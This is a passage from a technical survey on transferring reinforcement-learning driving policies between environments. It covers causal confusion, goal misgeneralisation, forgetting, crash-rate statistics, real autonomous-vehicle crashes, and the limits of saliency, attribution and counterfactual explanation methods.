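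Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Driving Tasks Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decision-making of Autonomous Vehicles*, later measured how often policies trained on one manoeuvre avoided collisions when used for the same manoeuvre or a different one at a simulated four-way junction with 15 other vehicles. Policies generally did best on the manoeuvre they had learned, and the policy for going straight never collided on its own task. Right turns went well regardless of which manoeuvre the policy had learned, because they were easy and had higher priority at the junction.

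However, Shu and colleagues used only 10 test episodes. A policy that crashes on a quarter of its trips has about a 6% chance of completing all ten without a crash (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). The map is therefore useful for finding poor matches between tasks, but a perfect score on it is weak evidence of safety.

### Cues that stop being reliable

A policy can also fail because it learned to rely on a signal that accompanied the right action in training but did not cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that include the dashboard can learn to predict braking from the light. When that network drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light comes on only after braking starts. A network trained on the same recordings with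 the dashboard hidden has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian instead.

This is *causal confusion*, in which a policy mistakes something correlated with the expert's action for the cause of that action. The policy that braked for painted stripes in the first section had the same problem. Relying on the dashboard light is worse in one respect, because the policy fails when only the driver changes, even if the town, the pedestrians and the weather stay the same.

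The car's own past movements can mislead a policy in the same way. De Haan and colleagues reproduce an earlier comparison of two imitation policies in a realistic video-game city, one of which also received the car's recent path as input. That policy better predicted the expert's actions in recordings it had not seen. When it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions, against 3.38 for the policy without the history, and needed 2.94 interventions, against 1.30. The margins on the collision figures were wide (±5.72 and ±2.55), but adding the history clearly did not improve the driving.

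In a related failure called the *inertia problem*, a car driven by an imitation policy slows to a stop and then stays there. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) traces the problem to a correlation in recordings of human driving, where a car that is barely moving usually isn't accelerating either, because it is in a queue or at a red light. The policy learns to use its own low speed as a cue not to accelerate. In CARLA tests, *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that the problem became more prominent as the amount of training data grew. Adding recordings from the same source does not remove the false cue if the correlation is just as strong in them.

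Tests on recordings tend to miss such errors because the policy's mistakes don't affect its later inputs. *CausalVAD* (2026) explains that a planner can score very well on recordings by extending the car's past path, which is sensible because a human was driving. In a closed-loop test, a small deviation enters the history, the planner extends it, and the error grows.

The usual error measure can also be insensitive to a planner's reliance on irrelevant road users. *CADET* (2026) audited the SparseDrive planner on recorded street scenes. On average, a road user that was physically relevant to the car's path influenced the plan 9.5 times as much as an irrelevant one. In individual frames, though, the most influential irrelevant road user influenced the plan as much as a relevant one. Suppressing the irrelevant ones changed the standard scores by less than 0.1 metres, so the scores could not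 show whether the planner had depended on them.

Closed-loop tests can also miss unsafe behaviour if they repeat the scenes used in training. In *PlanT 2.0* (2025), a planner in CARLA had learned to deal with a parked vehicle that pulls out in front of it. When the researchers moved the planner's car to less than 6 metres from that vehicle, the planner set a speed of 36 km/h and hit it. CARLA uses this scenario's arrangement of parked cars nowhere else, so a planner can recognise the scenario before the vehicle pulls out. The researchers recommend more varied timings and expert behaviour in the training data.

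de Haan and colleagues propose a direct way to look for the false cue. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs hidden. They then either ask an expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree, or let the different versions act and see which earn the most reward. This can separate the dashboard light from the pedestrian, but someone has to supply expert answers or let confused versions drive. That restricts the second option to a simulator, which must reproduce the false cue and the situation that exposes it.

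### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Causal confusion can make a policy look clumsy, as when a car stops and never starts again. A policy can also keep its skills in a new environment but earn little reward, because it behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one it was trained on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this *goal misgeneralisation*.

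Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers then put it in random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

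An ordinary success rate makes this failure hard to recognise. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Without the baseline, the agent might seem to have partly understood the task. An agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, and the small difference may come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

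Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour in this game by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and more randomness helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. In both cases, the researchers already knew which two goals they had to separate, but a team preparing a car for a new city has to guess.

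General rules about which features networks prefer may not help much in guessing which one an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) also trained agents in mazes, but found that shape tended to matter more than colour across those agents.

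Suppose a driving policy is meant to keep to a safe speed and trains in a town where the surrounding traffic always does so. Matching the traffic earns full reward. In a second town, where drivers speed past a school, the policy would speed past it too, with smooth steering and perfect lane-keeping. This example is hypothetical, and the experiments above involve no cars, but it shows why goal misgeneralisation worries safety researchers more than plain incompetence does. The policy is still skilled enough to carry out the wrong plan.

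In the CoinRun study, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent's critic and the separate actor that chose its actions had learned different stand-ins for the coin. An explanation built from the critic's values, like some of those in the previous section, could therefore describe a goal that the actor isn't following.

### Changed dynamics

In the merging example, a wet road made a stored prediction wrong. Changed dynamics can also make a policy fail by putting the agent in situations that were possible in training but that it had learned to avoid.

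In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) use a small maze to show how a learned habit can fail when the environment changes. At the start, the agent sees a green or a purple signal, and it must later reach the goal of the same colour. Once it has learned to take one path after green and another after purple, its position reveals which signal it saw, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents that had done well without ice now often went to the wrong goal, and the average return over 10 trials dropped.

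The ice mattered because it broke the link between position and signal, which only the agent's own habit had created in the original maze. Suau and colleagues call this effect *policy confounding*. It shows that reinforcement learning does not protect against false cues, even though the agent collects its own experience. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this failure from the usual difficulty of adapting to a new environment, since the agent only needs to handle a different path through the old one.

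A car could acquire the same habit at a motorway junction. If it always moves into the left lane for one exit and the right lane for another, it can infer its exit from its lane. If a skid or another driver then forced it into the other lane, it would take the wrong exit. An engineer who inspected the policy beforehand would find that it relied on the lane, but might not see a problem, because it is reasonable for a driver to look at the lane.

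Other drivers' behaviour is part of the dynamics too. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) includes a CARLA task in which the other vehicle drives aggressively during training but always slows down to block the car during testing. Another trains the policy among slow trucks and fast motorcycles, then changes the relation between vehicle type and speed.

### Forgetting and what survives it

Fine-tuning is the standard response to all of these mismatches, but it can make the policy worse at tasks it had already learned. Isele and colleagues fine-tuned each intersection network on a second task, then retested it on the first. Its performance on the first task had fallen, though it still did better than a network trained only on the second. Such losses, usually called *catastrophic forgetting*, occur because the new training changes weights that the old task depended on.

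The researchers also trained a single network on all five intersections in turn. Training on the straight-on crossing improved performance on every task at first, but after about 5,000 trials, performance on right turns began to fall. Later training on the six-lane crossing helped with the two-lane left turn but made the network forget the single-lane tasks. So when an operator extends a car's service area, a good result in the new district doesn't show that the car is still safe in the old one.

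A retrained agent forgets selectively and may keep an unwanted goal after losing a useful skill. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one object and then on another. They then offered each agent pairs of objects in 276 test environments, many of which contained objects that no agent had trained on. Agents continued to value features of the first object after the second stage of training, even when the second object did not share them. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably.

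Two driving policies may train on the same two towns and pass the same tests there, yet behave differently in a third town because they saw the first two in a different order. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training sequence, with good accuracy in their mazes. It is unknown whether anything similar is possible for a driving network.

### A teacher regulated by the student's safety

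One response is to keep the source policy as a teacher and control how much it influences the student. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for lane changes on a simulated motorway. The teacher trained on a simpler road, where it earned reward only for the distance it moved. The student has to reach the right-hand lane quickly without crashing, and it incurs a safety cost whenever it is less than 1.2 seconds from another vehicle at its current speed.

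The safety cost governs the teacher's influence in two ways. If the cost at one step exceeds a threshold, the teacher takes over for the rest of the episode. The threshold rises as interventions become rarer, which gives the student more freedom. The teacher's preferences also enter the value that the student learns for each action:

target value = reward + β · log π_T(a|s) + γ · (value of the next state)

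Here π_T(a|s) is the probability that the teacher would choose the student's action. Its logarithm is about −0.7 for an action the teacher would choose half the time and −4.6 for one it would choose once in a hundred times. The multiplier β rises when the student breaks its safety limit and falls when the student stays within it. The penalty for the rarer action is 4.6 at β = 1 and 0.46 at β = 0.1. A third mechanism gives less weight to recorded teacher actions that the student would be unlikely to take.

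The student trained with the regulated teacher crashed in 1%, 1% and 2% of test episodes in light, medium and heavy traffic. A student that only started from the teacher's weights crashed in 2%, 3% and 5%, and PPO-Lag, a standard safety-constrained method without a teacher, crashed in 5%, 5% and 6%. In this test, ordinary fine-tuning reduced crashes, and the regulated teacher reduced them further. Each training run was tested on 100 episodes, so the smaller differences amount to a few crashes per run.

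In a version without the three mechanisms, the teacher intervened according to a fixed rule, and the student crashed in 34% to 39% of episodes. SAC-Lag, another constrained method, learned without a teacher and crashed in 6% to 9%. This is the closest the study comes to negative transfer. Apparently, a student can learn to drive dangerously even from a teacher that crashed in only 1% of episodes when it drove the target road itself.

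However, β measures how unsafe the student is, not whether the teacher's knowledge is correct for the target. If the teacher has learned something false, such as the wrong rate at which cars slow down in the rain, close calls will push the student further towards the teacher. Huang and colleagues did not test a teacher that was dangerous in the target.

Nor do they claim a safety guarantee. They prove a limit on the difference between the teacher's return and the return collected while teacher and student share control:

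difference ≤ √2 · (1 − ω) · R_max · √(−log δ) / (1 − γ)²

R_max is the largest reward for one step, δ is the lowest probability that the student gives any action, and ω is the share of the disagreement between student and teacher that the teacher's interventions remove. With five actions, δ is at most 0.2. At the study's γ of 0.99, the right-hand side is then at least 17,900 · (1 − ω) · R_max. Two returns cannot differ by more than 100 · R_max anyway, so the limit adds information only if the teacher removes more than 99.4% of the disagreement. The limit also applies to return, which can stay the same while crashes increase.

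### Why average return hides the danger

A transferred policy can earn a similar reward in new traffic and still crash more often. Huang and colleagues tested their student policy in medium simulated traffic and among vehicles that followed paths recorded on a real motorway, US Highway 101. Its average reward was slightly higher with the recorded paths (47.64, compared with 47.34), but its crash rate was 9% instead of 1%. Some of these crashes may be artificial, because a replayed vehicle cannot brake for the car in front of it. Even so, someone who monitored only the reward would have concluded that the policy had transferred without problems.

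Ranking policies by reward would also have been misleading. On the recorded traffic, SAC-Lag earned a higher reward than PPO-Lag (44.89 versus 40.85) but crashed in more episodes (39% versus 15%).

The arithmetic is more extreme when crashes are rare. Suppose every trip adds 100 to the return and a crash subtracts 1,000. With one crash in 10,000 trips, the average return is 100 − 1,000/10,000 = 99.9. With one in 1,000, it is 99.0. The car now crashes ten times as often, but its average return has fallen by less than 1%, which a slightly faster route could offset.

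Designers can separate the two policies' long-run average scores by raising the crash penalty, but the penalty affects a test score only if a crash occurs. At a penalty of 100,000, the averages would be 90 and 0. In a test of 100 trips, however, the more dangerous policy has a 90% chance of not crashing, in which case it scores 100 under either penalty.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that can pursue either the intended goal or a substitute that differs from it only in rare situations. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training situations. A policy that follows the substitute loses at most 1 in those situations and nothing elsewhere, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once a policy's average return is within ε of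 the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, training may accept the substitute. Those situations may be common in the target environment, where the policy could lose much more.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimising the worst-case *regret* instead, which is the gap between what a policy earns in a situation and what the best policy would earn there. A second program searches for situations with a large gap and adds them to the training, so that rare situations are no longer lost in an average. They prove that this rules out goal misgeneralisation if the optimisation works well enough. In their grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted it better than domain randomisation did, but not always. The approach also needs a simulator that can produce the situations that expose the wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those situations.

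Counting crashes directly avoids the problem with averages but takes many trips. If the true crash rate is p, the chance of n trips without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs this chance to be at most 5% when p = 0.001:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Showing with 95% confidence that a driving policy crashes on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips requires about 3,000 trips without a crash. If one crash occurs, the requirement rises to about 4,750 trips. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 trips without a crash. One crash in 100 test episodes is compatible with a true crash rate of up to 4.7% at the same confidence level.

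The calculation also assumes that the test trips are a fair sample of the trips to come. Three thousand dry trips give no statistical limit on the crash rate in rain, and trips in the source town give no limit on the crash rate in the target town. If the team changes the policy after a crash, the count starts again because the earlier trips tested a different policy.

### Evidence from real roads

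Very little research on transfer involves a real car. Isele and Cosgun (2017), in *Transferring Autonomous Driving Knowledge on Simulated and Real Intersections*, used sensor recordings from an automated vehicle at a T-junction in Mountain View, California. A person in the vehicle had labelled the moments when a left turn would have been safe. The researchers trained on about a minute of recording, in which about 20 cars passed, and tested on a separate recording from the same junction.

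In Isele and Cosgun's experiments, a network pretrained in simulation passed 90% success on the training recording in about half the iterations needed by a network trained from scratch. On the test recording, success levelled off at 80%. The policy never controlled the vehicle, and the recorded drivers could not react to it. When Isele and Cosgun returned the fine-tuned network to the simulated left turn, it waited until time ran out in every trial. They suspected that it had overfit the short recording.

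Companies publish research more readily than the training history of a particular release, so it is hard to establish how far reinforcement learning shapes the software now driving on public roads. Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, reported in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) that adding reinforcement learning to imitation reduced failures by more than 38% in their most difficult simulated test scenarios. The paper shows that Waymo has worked on the technique, but not which policy its cars use.

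A wrong assumption in a driving system can contribute to a fatal crash. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labels such as vehicle and bicycle, and each time it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The Board concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone, and it also criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks.

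In October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, but its software treated the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but not when a person is under the car. In its recall report to the federal road-safety regulator the following month, Cruise identified the fault in the software that detects collisions and chooses the response.

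The official accounts of both crashes describe failures of perception, programmed assumptions and human supervision. They do not attribute either crash to knowledge that a reinforcement-learning agent acquired in one setting and reused in another, so neither is evidence about a transferred policy. No public investigation appears to have traced any road crash to such a policy. This is weak evidence of safety, because an investigator would find it hard to establish the link without the policy's training history and a copy of the policy from before the transfer.

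## Finding which parts of the scene a policy relies on

An engineer with access to a policy can show it any scene and see how its output changes. Most methods for finding what a policy relies on do this systematically. They differ in how much of the scene they change and in whether the changed scene could occur on a road.

### Gradients and blurring

A gradient saliency map measures how sensitive the policy's output is to each pixel. If F(x) is the policy's score for braking when it receives image x, the map shows, for each pixel i:

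saliency = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

The gradient is the change in the score per unit change in a pixel's brightness. One backward pass through the network, the same kind of calculation that training uses, computes it for every pixel. But the gradient describes the effect of only very small changes to the image, not large ones such as the disappearance of a pedestrian.

Perturbation saliency makes larger changes to the image, blurring one small region at a time and recording how much the policy's output changes. Object saliency, a variant, finds whole objects in the image, covers each with the background colour and records the change in action value. Attention maps show weights that some networks calculate as they process the image, so engineers cannot get one from a finished policy that has no attention component.

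Both gradients and blurring can miss things that matter. Let a and b measure how clearly an image shows painted stripes and a pedestrian, from 0 (absent) to 1 (clear), and take two made-up policies:

either cue is enough: F = a + b − ab

both cues are needed: F = ab

When both cues are clear, each policy has a braking score of 1. For the policy that needs only one cue, the gradient for the stripes is 1 − b, which is 0, and the gradient for the pedestrian is also 0. The saliency map is therefore blank, even though the policy is braking because of these cues. Blurring one cue doesn't change the score either, because the other is enough to make the policy brake.

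### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Attribution methods try to avoid such blanks by dividing the whole score among the inputs. *Integrated gradients* starts from a neutral input x′, called the baseline, and moves in small steps towards the real input x. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by how far each input moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

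With an empty road as the baseline, a and b both rise from 0 to 1. At a fraction t along this path, the gradient for the stripes in the either-cue policy is 1 − t, which averages 0.5 over the whole path. The pedestrian also gets 0.5, so the two shares add up to the full score of 1.

*Shapley values*, which come from game theory, are another way to divide the score among features. Each feature's value is the average amount it adds to the score when the features are added one at a time, in every possible order. In the either-cue policy, whichever cue comes first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each averages 0.5. The exact calculation soon becomes impractical, because 20 road users already produce about a million combinations (2²⁰) to evaluate. Most programs therefore estimate the values from a sample.

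The same calculations for the policy that needs both cues give:

| | Either cue is enough | Both cues are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient for each cue | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in the score when one cue disappears | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients for each cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One driving policy might brake for pedestrians and another for crosswalk stripes. Attribution produces an explanation for each policy's braking, but the explanations are identical. In a town where people cross away from the stripes, the first policy brakes and the second hits them. Erasing the stripes from the image is enough to tell the policies apart, because only the second stops braking.

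Attributions have still helped to find faults. In a 2022 preprint, *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver*, Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk applied integrated gradients to two policies that together drive a car on a simulated motorway. One chooses among six manoeuvres, such as following the lane or changing it, and the other sets the acceleration while the car follows its lane. Their inputs are lists of 372 and 162 numbers, respectively, describing the car, the road and nearby vehicles. The baseline was an empty three-lane motorway with the car at the speed limit. The researchers calculated attributions over 5 hours of driving for the manoeuvre policy and 3.5 hours for the acceleration policy.

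Many of the patterns matched what a human driver would expect. The car's distance from the centre of its lane mattered much more in lane changes than in lane following, and other vehicles' positions mattered more when the car was braking. But the weight on other vehicles' positions correlated only weakly with the car's own speed. The researchers had expected a strong dependence, because a driver has to compare the gap ahead with the speed. The weak correlation is a reason to test the policy on faster roads, though it doesn't show that the policy brakes too late there.

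The attributions also revealed two programming errors. The software had scaled the car's lateral position to a range of −2 to 0 instead of −1 to 1. One block of inputs had no attribution in any sample because a mistake in joining parts of the network kept the policy from using some of its information. A team could run the same check after connecting a transferred policy to another vehicle's sensors. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk did not report how fixing the errors affected the driving, and they acknowledge that knowing what a decision depends on does not explain why the agent makes it.

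### A transfer failure in Duckietown

In *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020) used saliency to investigate why a driving policy failed on unfamiliar roads. The policy drove in Duckietown, a simulated town for small robot cars. It used a colour camera image to choose a speed and a steering angle, and earned reward for staying near the centre of the right-hand lane and pointing along it.

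The method, SSINet, trains a second network to hide as much of the image as possible without changing what the policy does:

1. The researchers train the driving policy, then freeze its weights.
2. The policy drives, and they record 50,000 images with the action it chose for each.
3. The second network produces a *mask*, a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the image by the mask leaves some pixels visible and turns others dark.
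4. The frozen policy receives the masked image, and training adjusts the mask to reduce a loss.

For one image s, the loss is:

L = ½‖π_m(s) − π_e(s)‖² + α‖mask‖₁

Here π_e(s) is the policy's action for the full image and π_m(s) is its action for the masked one. The first term grows when hiding pixels changes the action. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it grows with the visible area, and α sets its weight. Together they favour a small visible region that is enough to produce nearly the same action.

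This makes the mask similar to the sufficiency measure in the first section, and it has the same limitation. For the policy that brakes for either stripes or a pedestrian, the stripes alone are sufficient to make it brake, so the mask could hide the pedestrian. A dark region therefore doesn't prove that the policy ignores what is there.

On the training road, the mask kept the white edge line and the yellow center dashes. As Shi and colleagues raised α, the mask shrank to the inner sides of the lines and the parts nearest the car. They also compared SSINet with older saliency methods by training new agents that saw only the pixels each method kept. In the racing game Enduro, these agents scored 2,755 with SSINet's masks, 1,741 with perturbation saliency and 820 with gradient saliency. This shows that SSINet's masks keep enough information to play well, but it is less informative about what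 the original agent used, because the new agents learned from the masked images.

The driving policy had trained on a single map named "empty". The researchers tested it without further training on ten maps (five road layouts, each with a plain grassy background and a city background), running 15 episodes per map. Its return fell considerably on several of them. At one corner, the car had to turn left beside grass and a lake, which it had never done in training. The mask gradually moved from the white edge line to the grass and water, and the car got stuck. Shi and colleagues call this *attention shift*.

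This diagnosis is more useful to an engineer than a lower return, because it suggests changing the scenery beside the training road. But the mask may have moved because the car had already drifted off course, where it sees less of the edge line and more of the lake. The mask network had also learned from the original map, so its output on the unfamiliar corner may not have reflected what the policy relied on. The road itself probably contributed too, because the return also fell on the difficult zigzag layout without the city background. Painting over the lake, or putting the car back on course halfway through the bend, would help separate these explanations.

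Another reason for caution is that the masks appear to leave out pixels that affect the policy. On nine of the ten maps, the policy earned more with masked images than with full ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the masks keep what matters and filter out distractions. But if hiding the distractions improved the driving, they had been affecting the policy, and an engineer investigating a failure needs to see them most of all.

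### What the correlation measured

Shi and colleagues also looked for a numerical link between attention and performance. They labelled by hand the parts of the image that the policy ought to use, the right edge line and the dashed centre line, and scored each mask on two measures:

feature overlap = share of the labelled lines that the mask keeps

background elimination = share of everything else that the mask hides

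A mask that keeps 80% of the lines and hides 90% of the background has a product of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Leaving the whole image visible gives 0, and so does hiding all of it. The product correlated strongly with return on the four maps reported. R², the share of the variation in return that a straight-line relationship accounts for, was 0.66 on the training map, 0.70 and 0.76 on two others, and 0.50 on the zigzag map.

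However, every mask in this analysis belonged to the same policy. The researchers varied the mask size by changing α and measured how well the policy drove with each mask. The correlation shows that this policy drives worse when a mask hides the lane lines or leaves too much background visible, which is good evidence of what it relies on. It doesn't show that policies with better attention transfer better, which would require comparing several policies, and it doesn't link the attention shift at the corner to the failure there. The masks' scores also came from only ten images of the training map.

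The hand labels also rest on the assumption that a policy should use the same lines a person would, so a policy that steered safely by the left edge of the road would score badly.

The result also depends on how one combines the two measures. F1, a standard score, averages feature overlap with precision, the share of the visible area that lies on the lines. Its R² with return was only 0.02 to 0.16, so a researcher who had chosen F1 would have reported almost no relationship. F1 and the product can rank masks differently. If the lines fill 5% of the image, the mask above, with a product of 0.72, has an F1 of 0.43. A tighter mask that keeps 50% of the lines and hides 98% of the background has a lower product, 0.49, but a higher F1, 0.53. Another standard measure, the area under the curve, correlated with return slightly more strongly than the product did, so the link does not depend on a single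 formula.

A separate comparison of three learning algorithms does involve different policies. The two weaker ones, SAC and TD3, kept nearly all of the lane lines but also much of the background, while the best, PPO, kept mostly the lines. This fits the attention explanation, but the three policies learned by different methods, so many other differences between them could account for the result.

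### Editing the scene

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, made a more general objection. They collected 46 claims about Atari agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. The original researchers had proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour in 40 cases, but had supported it with further experiments in only 3. It is hard to see how anyone could test some of the claims, such as the explanation that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

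They recommend writing each explanation as a prediction. If certain objects are salient because the agent has learned a particular concept, the pattern should persist when those objects move. To test such predictions, they used Toybox, a version of Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Moving an object in the game's state produces a normal picture, whereas blurring a patch produces one that the game would never display, and a network may respond differently to such a picture than to a real one.

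Their first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Saliency maps light up when a tunnel opens in the wall, which has led people to believe that agents aim for tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks and the tunnel sideways, the bright area did not reliably move with them. In Amidar, a maze game, enemies seemed more salient when they were near the player. When the researchers varied this distance, its correlation with saliency was almost zero, between −0.06 and 0.04.

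In the third test, the saliency maps for Amidar often highlighted the score displayed on the screen, which a player does not need. Atrey and colleagues tried resetting the displayed score, randomising it, freezing it and making it count down. The agent earned a different total under every change, often because it died early, so it did depend on the displayed score. The maps had correctly identified this dependence, but they stayed much the same under every change and did not show which changes would be harmful.

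These results justify the researchers' conclusion that saliency is a tool for exploring rather than explaining, although the games are simple and both agents used the same learning algorithm. In the Breakout and enemy tests, they measured changes in saliency but not in the agent's movements. An agent might aim for tunnels even if its saliency maps are inconsistent. Editing the scene and recording the action is a more direct test of a driving policy, as when the engineer erased the stripes in the first section. Testing all four combinations of stripes and pedestrian would also show whether the car needs both cues.

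An edit can also change more than the engineer intended. If she moves a pedestrian from the crossing to the open road, the pedestrian may end up nearer the car, and the car may brake for that reason. Atrey and colleagues borrow the term "fat-hand" interventions for such edits. Editing also tests only the cues that someone thinks of, and a saliency map can suggest others. Without one, few people would have thought of changing the score in Amidar, and the dashboard light from the previous section would be just as easy to overlook.

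### Counterfactual inputs

An engineer can also name an action the policy did not take and have a program search for the smallest edit to the scene that would make the policy take it. This gives a counterfactual explanation, such as "the car would have changed lane if the vehicle ahead had been closer".

The search is difficult with images. A network's output can flip after tiny changes to many pixels that a person would see as noise, if at all. Programs that generate whole new images avoid this but can produce impossible scenes, such as vehicles beside the road. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation*, search through a list of vehicles instead of an image:

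1. They train a policy on overhead images of a simulated motorway or roundabout.
2. They distil it into a small student network, which receives the positions and speeds of the vehicles as numbers.
3. They adjust those numbers until the student chooses the requested action.
4. They draw the changed scene as images and give them to the original policy. The counterfactual is valid only if the original policy changes its action and agrees with the student.

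The search in step 3 minimises:

λ · (student's output − requested output)² + distance between the original and changed scenes

The first term pushes towards the requested action, and the second keeps the change small. In one example, a policy chose to speed up, and the researchers asked what would make it move left instead. The program moved the vehicle ahead closer to the car, and the policy changed lanes.

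| Learning algorithm of the original policy | Valid on the motorway | Valid at the roundabout |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 97.4% | 68.0% |
| DQN | 87.4% | 60.6% |
| PPO | 97.4% | 86.8% |

At the roundabout, between 13% and 39% of the counterfactuals failed the check. A failure can mean that the search did not find a change that works, or that the student and the original policy disagree. Without step 4, an engineer could have mistaken some of these counterfactuals for accurate explanations. The failure rate also depends on λ. Lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.1, which gives more weight to keeping changes small, reduced validity for PPO on the motorway from 97.4% to 22.3%.

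A high validity rate is not enough either if almost everything in the image changes, because the reader cannot tell what made the difference. One image-generating method reached 99.8% validity for the DQN policy on the motorway, but it altered about 99% of the pixels. The method of Samadi and colleagues altered 1.8%. They claim that it guarantees plausible scenes. It does draw every vehicle properly, but nothing in its formula keeps vehicles on the road or stops them from overlapping.

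The researchers did not test a policy after transfer, but counterfactuals would be useful for this because they can express reliance as a distance. Suppose the search finds that a policy would brake only if a pedestrian were within 12 metres, but the car needs 15 metres to stop on the target town's wet roads. The engineer then knows the policy is unsafe there before anyone drives the car. A saliency map that highlighted the pedestrian would have looked reassuring because it would not show the 12-metre threshold.

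The search can only change what is on the student's list. In these experiments, the list does not include painted stripes, the colour of the road or the weather, so if a policy relied on any of them, the search would still explain its decisions in terms of vehicles.

### Training on attributions

Two 2026 works use these methods in training, not just for inspection. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Duckietown policy in simulation and transferred it directly to a physical robot. Domain randomisation, the usual preparation for such a transfer, varies the simulator's appearance during training so that the policy learns to tolerate differences from reality. Their method, XFD, uses attributions to decide which parts of the image to vary.

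First they train a teacher with ordinary domain randomisation and freeze it. DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares the network's activity with its activity for a reference input, then gives each pixel a score A between 0 and 1 for its contribution to the teacher's wheel commands. Next, the program alters the image's colours, textures and lighting. It does this with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Changing the strength of the waves mostly affects appearance, and leaving their alignment alone preserves shapes such as lane lines. Finally, the program blends the two images:

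training image = original + (1 − A) × (altered − original)

A pixel with a score of 0.9 receives 10% of the alteration, and one with a score of 0.1 receives 90%. The student policy learns to drive from these images. Training also penalizes the student if its actions differ from the teacher's, and applies separate penalties if its attributions differ from the teacher's.

On two physical tracks, with ten runs per track, the student travelled 2.9 times as far as its teacher on average before the run ended, and 3.5 times as far when there were obstacles. A policy without domain randomisation covered very little distance. Unusually for this subject, these results come from a real vehicle, though a very small one. However, they do not separate collisions from other failures. In most tests, the student also strayed further from the centre of its lane than the teacher did. Yao and colleagues attribute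 this largely to the other policies' short or cautious runs, but on one simulated track all three policies covered similar distances, and the student's average deviation was still twice the teacher's.

The experiment does not show how much the attributions contributed, because the student differed from the teacher in several ways, including the Fourier alterations, the gradual increase in their strength and the penalties. A student trained with the same alterations spread evenly over the image would have made a better comparison.

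Protecting whatever the teacher relies on also risks passing on false cues. If the teacher brakes for stripes, the stripes get high scores and the program leaves them almost unaltered. The student then sees clean stripes in every image, and the penalties discourage it from relying on anything else. It could learn the false cue more reliably than it would under ordinary randomisation, which would vary the paint.

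Yao and colleagues report that the student's attribution maps concentrate on lane boundaries and obstacles, both in simulation and on the real track. They say this agrees with the driving results but does not establish a universal causal relationship. The maps are weaker evidence of what the student relies on than they would be for a policy trained differently, because training rewarded the student for producing maps like its teacher's.

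### Matching attention between towns

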